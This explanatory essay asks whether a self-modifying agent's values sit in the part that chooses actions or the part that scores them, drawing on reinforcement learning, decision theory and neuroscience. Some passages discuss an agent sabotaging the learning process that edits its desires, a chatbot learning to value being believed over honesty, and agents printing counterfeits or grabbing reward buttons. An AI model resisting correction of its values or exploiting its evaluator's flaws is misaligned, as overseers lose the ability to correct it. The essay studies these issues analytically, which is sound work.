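# Which part of a self-modifying agent holds its values: the part that chooses actions or the part that evaluates them

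## The choosing part, the evaluating part, and how they come to disagree

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its situation and acts to bring about some results rather than others. Many agents have one part that produces actions, here called the selector, and another that scores actions, plans or outcomes as better or worse, here called the evaluator. In a chess program, the selector is a search routine that proposes moves, and the evaluator is a scoring function that rates the positions those moves lead to. People seem to have something like both. When someone picks up a phone at midnight while judging that sleep would be better, their selector and evaluator disagree.

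In an agent that cannot modify itself, this kind of mismatch is little more than a performance defect. But a self-modifying agent, which can inspect and rewrite its own workings, could remove the conflict by changing its selector to fit its evaluator or its evaluator to fit its selector. The resulting agent, its successor, will act differently depending on which part was changed. To tell whether the successor still has the old agent's values, we have to know which part held them.

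### Three designs

The simplest design comes from expected utility theory, an account of how to choose when it is uncertain what an act will lead to. It needs a probability for each outcome given each act, and a utility function $U$, which assigns every outcome a number. The expected utility of an act $a$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the ideal agent takes the act for which this average is largest:

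$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a EU(a).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it leaves the agent dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the agent takes the umbrella. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If they were 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10, the outcomes would keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes a choice, so only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary.

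For this agent, the question of which part holds the values does not arise. Its selector is the "argmax", the instruction to take whatever scores highest, which has no content until the evaluator supplies some. If $U$ changes, the choices change, and no other part of the agent could contain a liking for umbrellas. The connection can also run in the other direction, since most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference, so assigning a higher utility to dryness just is preferring to be dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as being as much about beliefs and desires as about choice, and about how they all cohere; in the ideal agent they do so by definition.

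Learning systems have more places to put things. In reinforcement learning, a system finds out what to do by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, for what it has just done. Sutton and Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject, list a policy, a reward signal and a value function among its main elements. The policy is a rule that gives, for each situation $s$, a probability for each action $a$:

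$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t = s).$$

The value function estimates how much reward is still to come. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the value of a situation under a policy is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right].$$

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, pairs this with an action value, $q_\pi(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on.

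In an actor-critic system, a learned policy called the actor selects actions, and a learned value function called the critic evaluates the states they lead to. Suppose the critic estimates the value of the agent's current state at 6. The agent turns left, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state the critic values at 7. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, turning left was worth 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, which is 1.3 more than the critic predicted. The system uses this difference to train both parts, raising the critic's estimate for the old state and the actor's probability of turning left there. If the result had been less than 6, both would have been lowered.

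The critic shapes the actor only during training. In proximal policy optimization, a widely used actor-critic method, the trained agent acts on the actor's output alone, so an engineer could delete the critic after training without changing what the agent does. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that actor and critic networks specialise in different features of the environment when they share no components. It also found that the critic affects the actor's updates in a way that leads the agent to collect data useful for the critic's own learning.

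A planner is different again, because it consults its evaluator at every decision. It proposes a batch of action sequences, runs each through a model of the world to predict what would follow, scores the predictions, and carries out the beginning of a sequence that scored well. A common score adds up the predicted rewards for the next $H$ steps and then puts a learned value on wherever the sequence ends:

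$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^H V(s_H).$$

This would be close to the ideal agent if it had unlimited computing power and a perfect model. But the selector in a planner includes the routine that proposes candidate plans, so the planner can't choose a plan that this routine never proposes, even if the evaluator would have scored it highest.

### Four things that go by the name of values

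Writers on agents use "values" to mean reward, the value function, the utility function or the dispositions in the policy, and it is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing.

Reward is the signal that arrives during training. Sutton and Barto treat it as coming from outside the agent, even when the hardware that computes it is inside the robot, because it defines the task. A value function predicts future reward, and a square's value can differ from the reward for leaving it. Their textbook has a small grid world in which any move out of one special square earns 10 points. Yet for an agent that moves at random, with $\gamma$ = 0.9, that square's value is only 8.8, because the move puts the agent near an edge, where it will probably bump into the wall and lose points. Leaving another special square earns 5 points, and that square's value is 5.3. Both values depend on the random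 policy, and the same squares would have higher values for an agent that avoided the walls.

A value function is a prediction, so it can be mistaken. An ideal agent may also have the wrong probabilities, but no observation can refute its utility function, because that function is the standard by which the agent judges outcomes, not a prediction about them.

Dispositions are what the policy tends to do, regardless of any score. An agent can have only dispositions. Sutton and Barto point out that genetic algorithms and similar methods never estimate values. These methods run many policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. The resulting agent may be very good at collecting reward even though no part of it evaluates anything.

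The meaning of "values" affects the question about self-modification. Herd, in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, suggests that the word might mean almost the same thing for humans as it does in reinforcement learning, an estimate of discounted future reward. Someone else who says that a person's values show in what the person does is using the word for dispositions. The two may agree on the facts, or they may disagree deeply about which of these things should be called values. The neutral term "evaluator" covers a critic's value function, a planner's scoring formula and an ideal agent's utilities, all of which score something. Reward in training often comes from outside the agent, so it need not be part of the evaluator.

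### Where disagreement comes from

Limited search is the most ordinary cause of disagreement. An agent with four possible moves per step, looking twenty steps ahead, faces about a trillion sequences. A planner that samples a few hundred of them will almost certainly miss the one its own formula would score highest. Many planners draw some of their candidates from a learned policy, which helps, but the policy rarely favors the same actions as the planner. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) explains that early systems of this type trained the policy independently of the planner, and that unless something ties the two together, the policy's actions are unlikely to be close to the planner's, especially in complicated environments.

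More search brings the selector closer to the evaluator's current scores, but it also tends to favor actions whose scores are too high. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by taking an agent that acted on its learned policy and letting a planner choose the actions instead. The agent's estimates of future reward then exceeded what it collected in nearly every environment, and performance improved only in Ant, a simulated walker, where the overestimate was smallest. The problem is that the value function evaluates the learned policy while the planner chooses the actions. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the value function stops being a reliable guide to the searching policy once that policy moves far from the learned one. Errors also last longer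 when a planner chooses the actions. An agent that greedily follows its estimates soon reaches an overrated situation and corrects the estimate, whereas the planner, as *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) argues, may not go there for a long time.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists four methods engineers use for this problem. They keep the learned policy close to the planner's behaviour by constraint, by imitation or by a penalty for deviating from it. All four bring the part that chooses by habit closer to the part that searches and scores. This is sensible when the aim is a robot that walks well, and the engineers did not need to ask which part's values the robot ends up with.

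Habit is another cause of disagreement. A disposition can outlast the training that gave it a purpose, partly because acting on it may involve no evaluation. Herd remarks, in the discussion under his essay, that when people act from habit the critic may become active only after the action, or never. Work on mice suggests how such a habit could form. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a left or a right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. In one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, dopamine tracked reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In the tail of the striatum, it tracked movement. This movement signal shrank as the mice came to take the same action predictably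 after the same sound, and grew again when the experimenters swapped in an unfamiliar noise. Rewards larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change it. When the experimenters triggered dopamine release there during a choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice.

In the researchers' models and experiments, the repetition signal was not enough to learn the task. The reward signal was needed to find the right action, which repetition then made stick. So a tendency can begin under the evaluator's guidance and later be strengthened by repetition. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* goes further, finding from computational models fitted to behaviour that habits strengthen only through repetition.

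The two parts can also disagree when the evaluator changes after the selector has learned. Psychologists create this situation deliberately by training an animal to press a lever for food, pairing the food with poison away from the lever, and then testing whether the animal still presses when no food comes. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first found, and a long series of studies confirmed, that pressing reflects the food's new value after moderate training but not after very long training. After very long training, the selector keeps choosing to press even though the evaluator now gives the food a lower value.

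Researchers disagree about how common this lag is. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many such studies the actions did not become habitual even after extensive training, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that habits can be hard to measure. If the devaluation was too weak, the subject still wants the outcome, and a goal-directed action is mislabeled as a habit. The animal evidence supports a lag under some conditions, but not a general law. There is little doubt that artificial agents can have such a lag, because an engineer can create one by retraining the critic and leaving the actor's weights unchanged.

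The last cause of disagreement requires no delay. Two parts can agree throughout training and then disagree when the situation changes, because they learned different things that happened to lead to the same actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

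They then examined the critic. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had not learned to value the coin either, but what it had learned differed from what the actor had learned. In a version of the game with an end wall that the character could pass through, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An actor that followed those estimates would have stopped there or come back, but this one ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The researchers describe what the actor had learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

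Calling the critic's peak a goal is partly an interpretation, since the critic forecasts reward and reward did arrive at that spot in every level it had trained on. The actor and critic still clearly disagree, and Langosco and colleagues conclude that an actor could pursue the wrong thing even if its critic had learned the true value function. More varied training helps with the original error. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that a policy can still learn a wrong goal when training approximately maximises average reward. It also shows that this cannot happen when training instead minimises the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable result, though existing methods do not always find such policies. Both remedies address the gap between what the designer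 intended and what the agent does, which is different from a disagreement between actor and critic, because the two could agree with each other and both miss the designer's intention.

### The delivery robot

Suppose a parcel delivery robot can take either a paved path or a lawn. Its evaluator scores the path 10 and the lawn 4, but its selector takes the lawn with probability 0.9. Any of the causes above could be responsible. Perhaps the path was closed for repairs while the robot was learning, and only the evaluator was updated after it reopened.

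The value of a situation under a policy is the sum of its action values, each weighted by how likely the policy is to take that action. By the robot's own scoring, then, its behaviour at this point is worth

$$V = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,q(s,a) = 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 10 = 4.6,$$

when 10 was available all along. (The scores stand for the worth of a whole route, so nothing later in the round complicates the sum.)

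Now let the robot read and edit its own program. This breaks an assumption that the textbook makes on purpose. Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as external to the agent because whatever defines the task must lie beyond the agent's power to change at will. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast agents who stand outside their environment, like someone playing a video game, with agents who are part of it and consist of the same sort of stuff. An agent of the embedded kind has parts that it can modify, and those parts can work at cross purposes. The robot is such an agent, and it can make one of three rewrites:

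- (A) It makes the selector follow the scores, so that it takes the path every time.
- (B) It raises the lawn's score from 4 to 12 and leaves the selector as it was.
- (C) It changes nothing.

Rewrite A keeps both scores and changes what the robot does on nine trips out of ten. Rewrite B keeps every probability in the selector and changes one number in the evaluator. That change reverses the order of the two routes, which rescaling a utility function could not do, so it is more than a change of units. It removes most of the conflict, but on one trip in ten the robot still takes the route that now scores lower. Rewrite C leaves both parts intact, so the conflict between them remains.

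Each of these rewrites could be said to preserve the robot's values. A keeps its standards, B keeps its tendencies, and C keeps everything, including its habit of acting against its own scores. The rewrite is itself an action, which the choosing part must produce and the evaluating part can score, so the robot's ranking of the three depends on which part does the ranking. B replaces the robot's values if they lie in its scores, and A replaces them if they lie in its tendency to cross the lawn.

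## The case for the evaluating part

Most people would say that the delivery robot makes a mistake on nine trips out of ten. It scores the paved path higher and then crosses the lawn. The case for the evaluator takes this description seriously and asks what has to be true for it to be right. The argument has three steps:

1. An agent's values are what make some of its choices mistakes by its own lights, and not merely in the eyes of its designer.
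2. Only the evaluator supplies a standard of that kind.
3. So a selector that departs from the evaluator is in error. It does not hold different values.

If the argument works, making the robot take the path every time is a repair, whereas raising the lawn's score to 12 removes the standard so that the behaviour no longer counts as a mistake.

The first premise is hard to give up entirely. If the robot's values were whatever it tends to do, it could never act against them. The scores let us measure its error, because its behaviour falls 5.4 short of the available 10. The selector's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, provide no such standard. An action isn't an error just because it is rarer, as a good player of rock-paper-scissors throws rock only a third of the time and makes no mistake on those throws. But values also explain behaviour, and someone who thinks this matters more than setting a standard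 will not accept that the first premise settles the question.

The second premise is easier to challenge. The CoinRun agent described above kept running to the end of the level even where its critic's estimates peaked earlier. If it had fallen into a pit on the way, we would naturally say, without consulting the critic, that it had failed at what it was trying to do. A defender of the evaluator can reply that either we observers supply the standard, or something inside the actor compares outcomes and is therefore an evaluator too. That is fair, since "evaluator" describes a function, not a particular component. But this reply brings the premise close to being true by definition, and it means we can't find an agent's values just by examining the part labelled "critic". It also implies that a policy produced by selection alone, with no part that scores anything, has no values, however single-mindedly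 it acts.

This conclusion has a problem, because a learned value function is a forecast and can be wrong. Suppose the path floods and the critic still scores it at 10. A selector that keeps to the lawn now departs from the critic's scores but collects more reward. If departing from a standard is an error, the critic is also in error, because its score departs from the reward. The argument that the selector doesn't hold the agent's values would then apply to the value function too.

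### Desires and the process that edits them

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, gives a reason to locate an agent's values in its value function rather than its reward function. He considers model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world and plans with it. His agent also learns a value function, which predicts reward. The agent can't query the reward function about hypothetical cases, so it learns what brings reward only from experience.

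He describes such a system as an agent joined to a simple process he calls a demon. The agent acts on its desires, though it starts out with none, and the demon edits them. The demon has access to the reward signal and to the agent's estimate of how well it is fulfilling its desires. If the agent reaches a situation it desires at 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon adjusts the desires to shrink the gap. It doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it works by rules of thumb, such as changing how desirable the agent finds whatever it is thinking about.

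In reinforcement learning terms, the desires are the learned value function plus a learned prediction of immediate reward, and the demon is the learning rule. The agent and the demon together form a system that maximises reward. The agent alone plans by its current desires, which Byrnes argues generally don't amount to a desire for reward.

Desires attach to concepts in the agent's model of the world. To aim at reward, the agent would need a concept of its own reward signal, and the learning process would have to make that concept desirable. Suppose a child learns that eating candy brings a reward of 5, and the idea of eating candy comes to have a desirability of 5. Years later, the child learns that certain signals in the brain accompany the candy. The idea of those signals predicts the reward equally well, but the prediction error is already 5 − 5 = 0, so there is nothing to correct and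 the new idea gains no appeal. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". The reward signal may also arrive too late to get much credit, if credit goes to whatever comes just before a surprise. Byrnes also suggests that learning may favour predictors that are simple functions of the senses, though he says he is still confused about how that works in the brain.

The agent could still come to want reward. Sometimes it will be thinking about the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrives, and the signal will get some of the credit. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, wanting more reward "other things equal", from a strong one, in which reward is all the agent cares about. Food and friendship get credit too, so he expects the weak drive to be more likely. Nearly all humans seem to have only the weak drive, if pleasure is close enough to the reward signal for the comparison to hold, though Byrnes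 doubts that it is. He still advises against controlling a robot with a reward button, because the robot might or might not want to grab the button.

This makes the value function a better candidate than reward for the part that holds the agent's values. The agent consults its value function when it plans, while reward affects its plans only through the demon's edits. But if the value function holds the agent's values, ordinary learning can change them. Byrnes expects that an agent that found out about the demon would by default try to sabotage it, unless it had come to like what the demon does. The reason is much the same as the one examined in the formal results on goal preservation. He compares this with his own case. He wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream drifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if the same process gradually made him stop loving his children.

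The model does not fit the argument from error neatly. Byrnes uses "desires" to mean everything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both. He thinks that someone who says "I didn't want to exercise, but I did it anyway" must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance, and he calls this almost tautological. If so, the selector never departs from the evaluator at the moment of choice, so the robot's trips across the lawn would be evidence that it desired the lawn.

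The evaluator in Byrnes's agent can be inconsistent. Because the demon edits it piecemeal, the same course of action may score high when the agent thinks about it one way and low when it thinks about it another way. Byrnes considers some incoherence like this inevitable. The second premise refers to a single standard, but such an agent may have several.

### A critic in people and in machines

Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like his agent. Herd makes a bolder claim in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, proposing that our preferences may be largely the output of a critic made up of the dopamine system, the amygdala and related areas. In the most extreme version, when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release. The same system would score small, temporary subgoals, such as writing one function of a program, so values and subgoals would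 lie on a single continuum.

The best evidence comes from animals making short, simple predictions. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system comes to respond to the light and stops responding to the food. If food follows only half the time, the light produces roughly half as much dopamine. Monkeys release dopamine when they are about to learn how much water they will get, even though knowing won't change the amount. Brain imaging in people shows activity consistent with dopamine release for both money and social rewards. Herd grants that none of this directly demonstrates a critic for abstract ideas such as freedom.

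A commenter objected that if such an open-ended critic found thinking about freedom rewarding, the agent would have no reason to do anything to get it. The commenter thought that only a strong grounding in basic needs, perhaps including built-in social motives, could prevent this. Herd answers that a critic can learn which thoughts don't lead to reward. Rodents learn not to expect food from the red light when a blue light comes on with it, and a person who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat will be very hungry by evening. This seems plausible for imagined food, where the body soon supplies a correction, but less convincing for an ideal like freedom, where the correction may be slow or may never come.

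Herd doesn't claim that the critic produces every action. When another commenter brought up heroin, which would excite the reward system of someone who doesn't want it, he replied that the critic is in charge "minus generalization errors", meaning that the actor does what the critic trained it to do except where that training generalizes badly to new situations. He thinks the critic is also directly in charge when we imagine an outcome before acting, because it evaluates that outcome. This is another version of the argument from error, in which the actor's departures from the critic count as errors because the critic trained it.

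If Herd is right, changing an agent's values would mostly mean changing one part of it, the critic. He imagines prompting a system to think about helping people get what they want, then raising the critic's weights for whatever concepts are active. The rest of the system, including its habits and representations, would then change to match.

Others have applied the same idea to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend. In *What Values May an AI Learn*, part of an introduction to alignment, the pseudonymous Towards Keeperhood (2026) treats an AI's critic as the component that determines its goals. The author imagines a chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings. Its trainers want it to value honesty, which here means saying what it believes. But raters sometimes punish a true statement because they think it is false, so a critic predicts the ratings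 better if it favours what the listener will believe. The chatbot then learns to value being believed instead. The author acknowledges that today's language models don't have separate acting and evaluating parts, but *Overview and Foundations*, from the same introduction, defends using the design on the grounds that any very capable AI will contain something analogous.

Towards Keeperhood gives more weight than Byrnes does to the risk that a critic will come to favour reward itself, since reward is what it learns to predict. The two positions may be closer than they look, because "finders keepers" protects the first concept only while it predicts reward accurately. In the chatbot's case, the raters' mistakes keep producing prediction errors, so the critic keeps learning, and a concept closer to "whatever gets a high rating" could replace the first one.

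### When means score as highly as ends

A value function scores a situation by everything likely to follow from it, so it gives high scores to means as well as ends. For example, having a train ticket for a holiday may score almost as high as the holiday itself. A list of high-scoring situations would therefore include some the agent doesn't ultimately care about, such as having the ticket.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this confusion can do. They are concerned with an AI that learns a person's goals, but the mathematics applies just as well to an agent passing its goals to a successor. Let $r(s)$ be the reward that a person's true ends assign to a state $s$. A policy is as good as its average reward per step in the long run, and $r_*$ is the best average that any policy can achieve. The value of a state is the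 total amount by which future rewards are expected to exceed that average when the agent starts there and follows the best policy:

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \uparrow 1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_*}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(S_t) - r_*\big) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right].$$

A substitute reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, for some $c > 0$, some $k$ and some $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (with 0 excluded),

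$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

Here $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The constants $c$ and $k$ only change the unit and the zero point.

Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state −1 and the terminal state a large reward $M$. In the first two, the agent can stay or move on. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$, while moving out of the instrumental state always leads to the terminal state. The agent then returns to the common state.

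Take $M$ = 100 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in each of the others. It collects 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible is −1 per step, from going to the instrumental state and staying there. Now mix in a little value, with $\beta$ = 0.05, measuring value relative to the common state:

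| State | True reward | Value | Substitute reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

An agent maximising the substitute stays in the instrumental state forever, which is the worst thing it could do by the true reward. The substitute still gives the terminal state by far the highest score, but going round the loop earns only (3.90 + 99.95) / 102 = 1.02 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 3.90 per step.

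Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of conflation has this result once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They also show how conflation can arise. A common way to learn someone's goals is to ask which of two short sequences of events they prefer, and to assume they compare only the rewards within each sequence. But people also care about where a sequence leaves them. If they do, and the comparisons are between single steps that together link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns the value function itself, up to a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example, complete conflation produces the worst outcome whenever $M$ is greater than $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$, which is only about 1.01 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

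The theorem about slight conflation covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition is probably too strict for real cases. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to the rewarding state but can easily linger in a promising one. They point to an agent that earlier researchers trained on a learned reward function in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key to finish the level, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

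A value function that scores the instrumental state at 97.06 is correct as a forecast. It is a mistake to treat that forecast as a reward, and a self-modifying agent could make this mistake by copying its critic's scores into its successor as final goals. The successor might then stop at the top of the ladder, even though the old agent, using the same scores as forecasts, would have gone on to the key.

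The case for the evaluator therefore needs a part that scores only ends. A utility function over final outcomes would work, but a learning agent may not have one. Herd notes that four food pellets produce a large dopamine response in an animal used to getting at most four, but only about 40% as much in one that has recently had ten. He concludes that people aren't maximising any single quantity. A better candidate may be the prediction of immediate reward, which Byrnes's agent learns separately from its value function. This prediction is inside the agent, which uses it to plan, but it can be wrong about things the agent has never encountered.

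### Counterfeit money

Suppose an agent has learned to seek a million dollars, and its value function gives counterfeit notes the same score as real ones. The online exchange *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* came to focus on what such an agent wants. One participant argued that it would print the money and be perfectly satisfied, because it would have fulfilled its true values even if its trainers were disappointed.

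With the counterfeits, the agent predicts exactly what will happen and scores it highly, so it isn't deceiving itself. If it considered altering its memory so that it believed it was rich, it would predict a future in which it had no money, and its current value function would score that future low, even though the altered agent would be pleased.

The other participant argued that an agent plans towards things in its model of the world, such as food or a promotion, and not towards the highest possible score from its value function, which only forecasts reward. The two had earlier argued about diamonds and "liemonds", imaginary fakes that the value function can't tell from diamonds and that are far easier to make in bulk. In this participant's view, an agent that had learned to seek diamonds might study geology or go to a jeweller. Its training would not have strengthened thoughts that lead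 specifically to liemonds, so it would have no reason to look for them unless it wanted a high score for its own sake.

The first participant replied that finding rare, high-scoring plans is what a good planner does, and gave a human example. Someone who values saving lives might decide to help people freeze their heads so that a computer can one day run their minds. That person's feelings about saving lives came entirely from living humans with bodies. The plan is a weird hack relative to what evolution selected for, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that the person had misread their own values.

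Both participants accepted that the crux was whether the agent optimises its value function. They also agreed that an agent does so if it searches through possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected score from that function. So part of their dispute is about what kind of agent people will build. The evaluator's blind spots can become the agent's aims if the agent consults it at every choice, but they may never show up in the agent's behaviour if the evaluator is a critic that trains an actor which then acts alone.

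The argument from error has an awkward consequence if the agent never thinks of counterfeiting and earns its million honestly, even though its value function would have scored a printing press higher. The argument implies that earning the money was a mistake by the agent's own standards. A defender could accept that, or could say that the evaluator's scores count only in situations like those it learned from, which is a sensible way to treat a forecast. But then something other than the evaluator has to determine when its scores count, which contradicts the second premise, that the evaluator is the agent's only standard.

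Whether an agent treats its evaluator's scores as its values or as a fallible forecast matters in practice if it can rewrite itself and discovers that the evaluator can't distinguish real banknotes from counterfeits. Fixing the flaw would score as a loss under the current evaluator, because the successor would pass up counterfeits that the evaluator counts as money. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the flaw alone if it takes the scores to be its values. If it treats them as a fallible forecast, it has a reason to fix the flaw, but it needs another source for the correct scores.

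## The case for the choosing part

An agent that distrusts its evaluator's scores can look for its values in its actions, all of which its selector produces. We credit people with values because values explain behaviour across many situations. Someone who values their health, for example, takes the stairs, turns down a cigarette and books a check-up. On this view, an evaluator that never alters a choice can't hold the agent's values, because it explains nothing the agent does.

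An engineer could delete the critic from some trained agents without changing what they do, so reversing the sign of every score the critic gives would not change what they do either. If the critic held these agents' values, this would reverse those values. It is hard to believe that an agent's values could be reversed without anyone ever being able to tell from its behavior.

The condition "never alters a choice" is demanding. A planner consults its evaluator at every step, so the evaluator helps produce the action, and by this argument its scores are among the agent's values. A critic that is still training an actor also fails the condition, because it alters later choices. A defender of the selector can say that such a critic shaped the agent's values but doesn't contain them, much as a piano teacher shapes a pupil's technique. The comparison is imperfect because the critic, unlike the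 teacher, is part of the agent that learns. The argument is clearest for an agent that has finished learning and acts without consulting any score.

### Preferences inferred from choices

This argument resembles revealed preference, a method economists use to infer what people prefer from what they choose. It goes back to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938. A shopper who buys apples when they could have afforded pears instead reveals a preference for the apples. To be consistent, the shopper must not buy the pears on another day when the same apples are affordable. If a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can construct a utility function that fits them without assuming that anything in the person's head computes it.

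The delivery robot is not consistent in this strict sense, because it faces the same two routes every day and takes the lawn only nine times in ten. A common way to handle such cases is to let the probability of a choice rise with its utility:

$$P(\text{lawn}) = \frac{e^{u_L}}{e^{u_L} + e^{u_P}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_L - u_P = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2.$$

The lawn now has higher utility than the path, though the robot's own evaluator ranks them the other way. If the economist treats the randomness as noise, the occasional trips down the path become the mistakes. The choices also fit a taste that varies from trip to trip, in which case none of them is a mistake.

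Revealed preference also doesn't identify the mechanism behind a choice. A planner that calculates its route and a trained habit that reacts to the sight of grass can reveal the same preference. Economists don't need to claim that a particular part of the agent holds its values, but the case for the choosing part depends on that claim.

### Heroin

A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* argues that avoiding heroin is learned behaviour. Over a lifetime, the critic trained the actor on other things, and what the actor learned happens to carry over to heroin, contradicting how the critic would respond to the drug itself. Someone who removed the reward circuitry and studied it alone would conclude that heroin was highly rewarding and miss that the person doesn't value it. The commenter thinks the actor stores that fact, and would also store the change if the commenter became addicted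 and started to value heroin.

The commenter gives another reason not to read a critic's scores as values. A critic starts out knowing very little, so it has to reward rough steps towards useful behaviour. Once the learner has reached that behaviour, it no longer needs those steps, and nothing requires it to care about them.

Herd replies that the critic takes part in the avoidance. He thinks he stays away from heroin because he has a huge preference against a life of stealing and scrounging for the next dose. He expects both parts to hold the relevant information, with the critic probably updating faster. In his view, someone who never thinks of the consequences decides based on the critic's prediction that heroin will feel wonderful, while someone who imagines withdrawal uses a rough sum that includes the critic's very low score for it.

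Part of this dispute comes from confusing the reward signal with the critic's forecast. A person's reward signal would surge if they took heroin, but the critic's forecast can already include the misery that follows. The example shows that a person's values aren't whatever would produce the most reward when they got it, but it doesn't show that the critic and the actor disagree.

But Herd also grants that the actor probably governs whether the person predicts withdrawal, which supports locating values there. Say the critic scores the first rush at 10 and the years afterwards at −50. Trying heroin then scores −40 if the actor leads the person to predict those years, and 10 if it doesn't. So two people with identical critics could behave differently, one avoiding heroin and the other trying it. If values are what explains behaviour, some of the difference between their values lies in their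 actors.

### What reward leaves behind

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued more generally that training reward shapes what an agent does but need not become the agent's goal. He later limited the claim to policy-gradient methods that use no model of the world. These methods, such as REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization, adjust a policy directly.

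The update rule for REINFORCE makes the point concrete. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights, $G$ for the total reward that followed an action, and $\alpha$ for the size of the learning step. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, the learning algorithm sets

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make $a$ more likely in $s$. Reward appears only as a multiplier. For example, a robot turns left with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is its only weight and starts at 0. If it turns left and receives a reward of 1, with $\alpha$ = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of turning left rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. The robot has no representation of the reward that caused this change.

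Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The processes active at those moments are mostly the ones for spotting and grabbing rubbish, so training strengthens those. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, which would train it to press the button more often. Turner sees no reason why it would want to, because training has not strengthened any tendency to seek button presses, and a robot clever enough to foresee the effect would also foresee that it would stop putting rubbish away.

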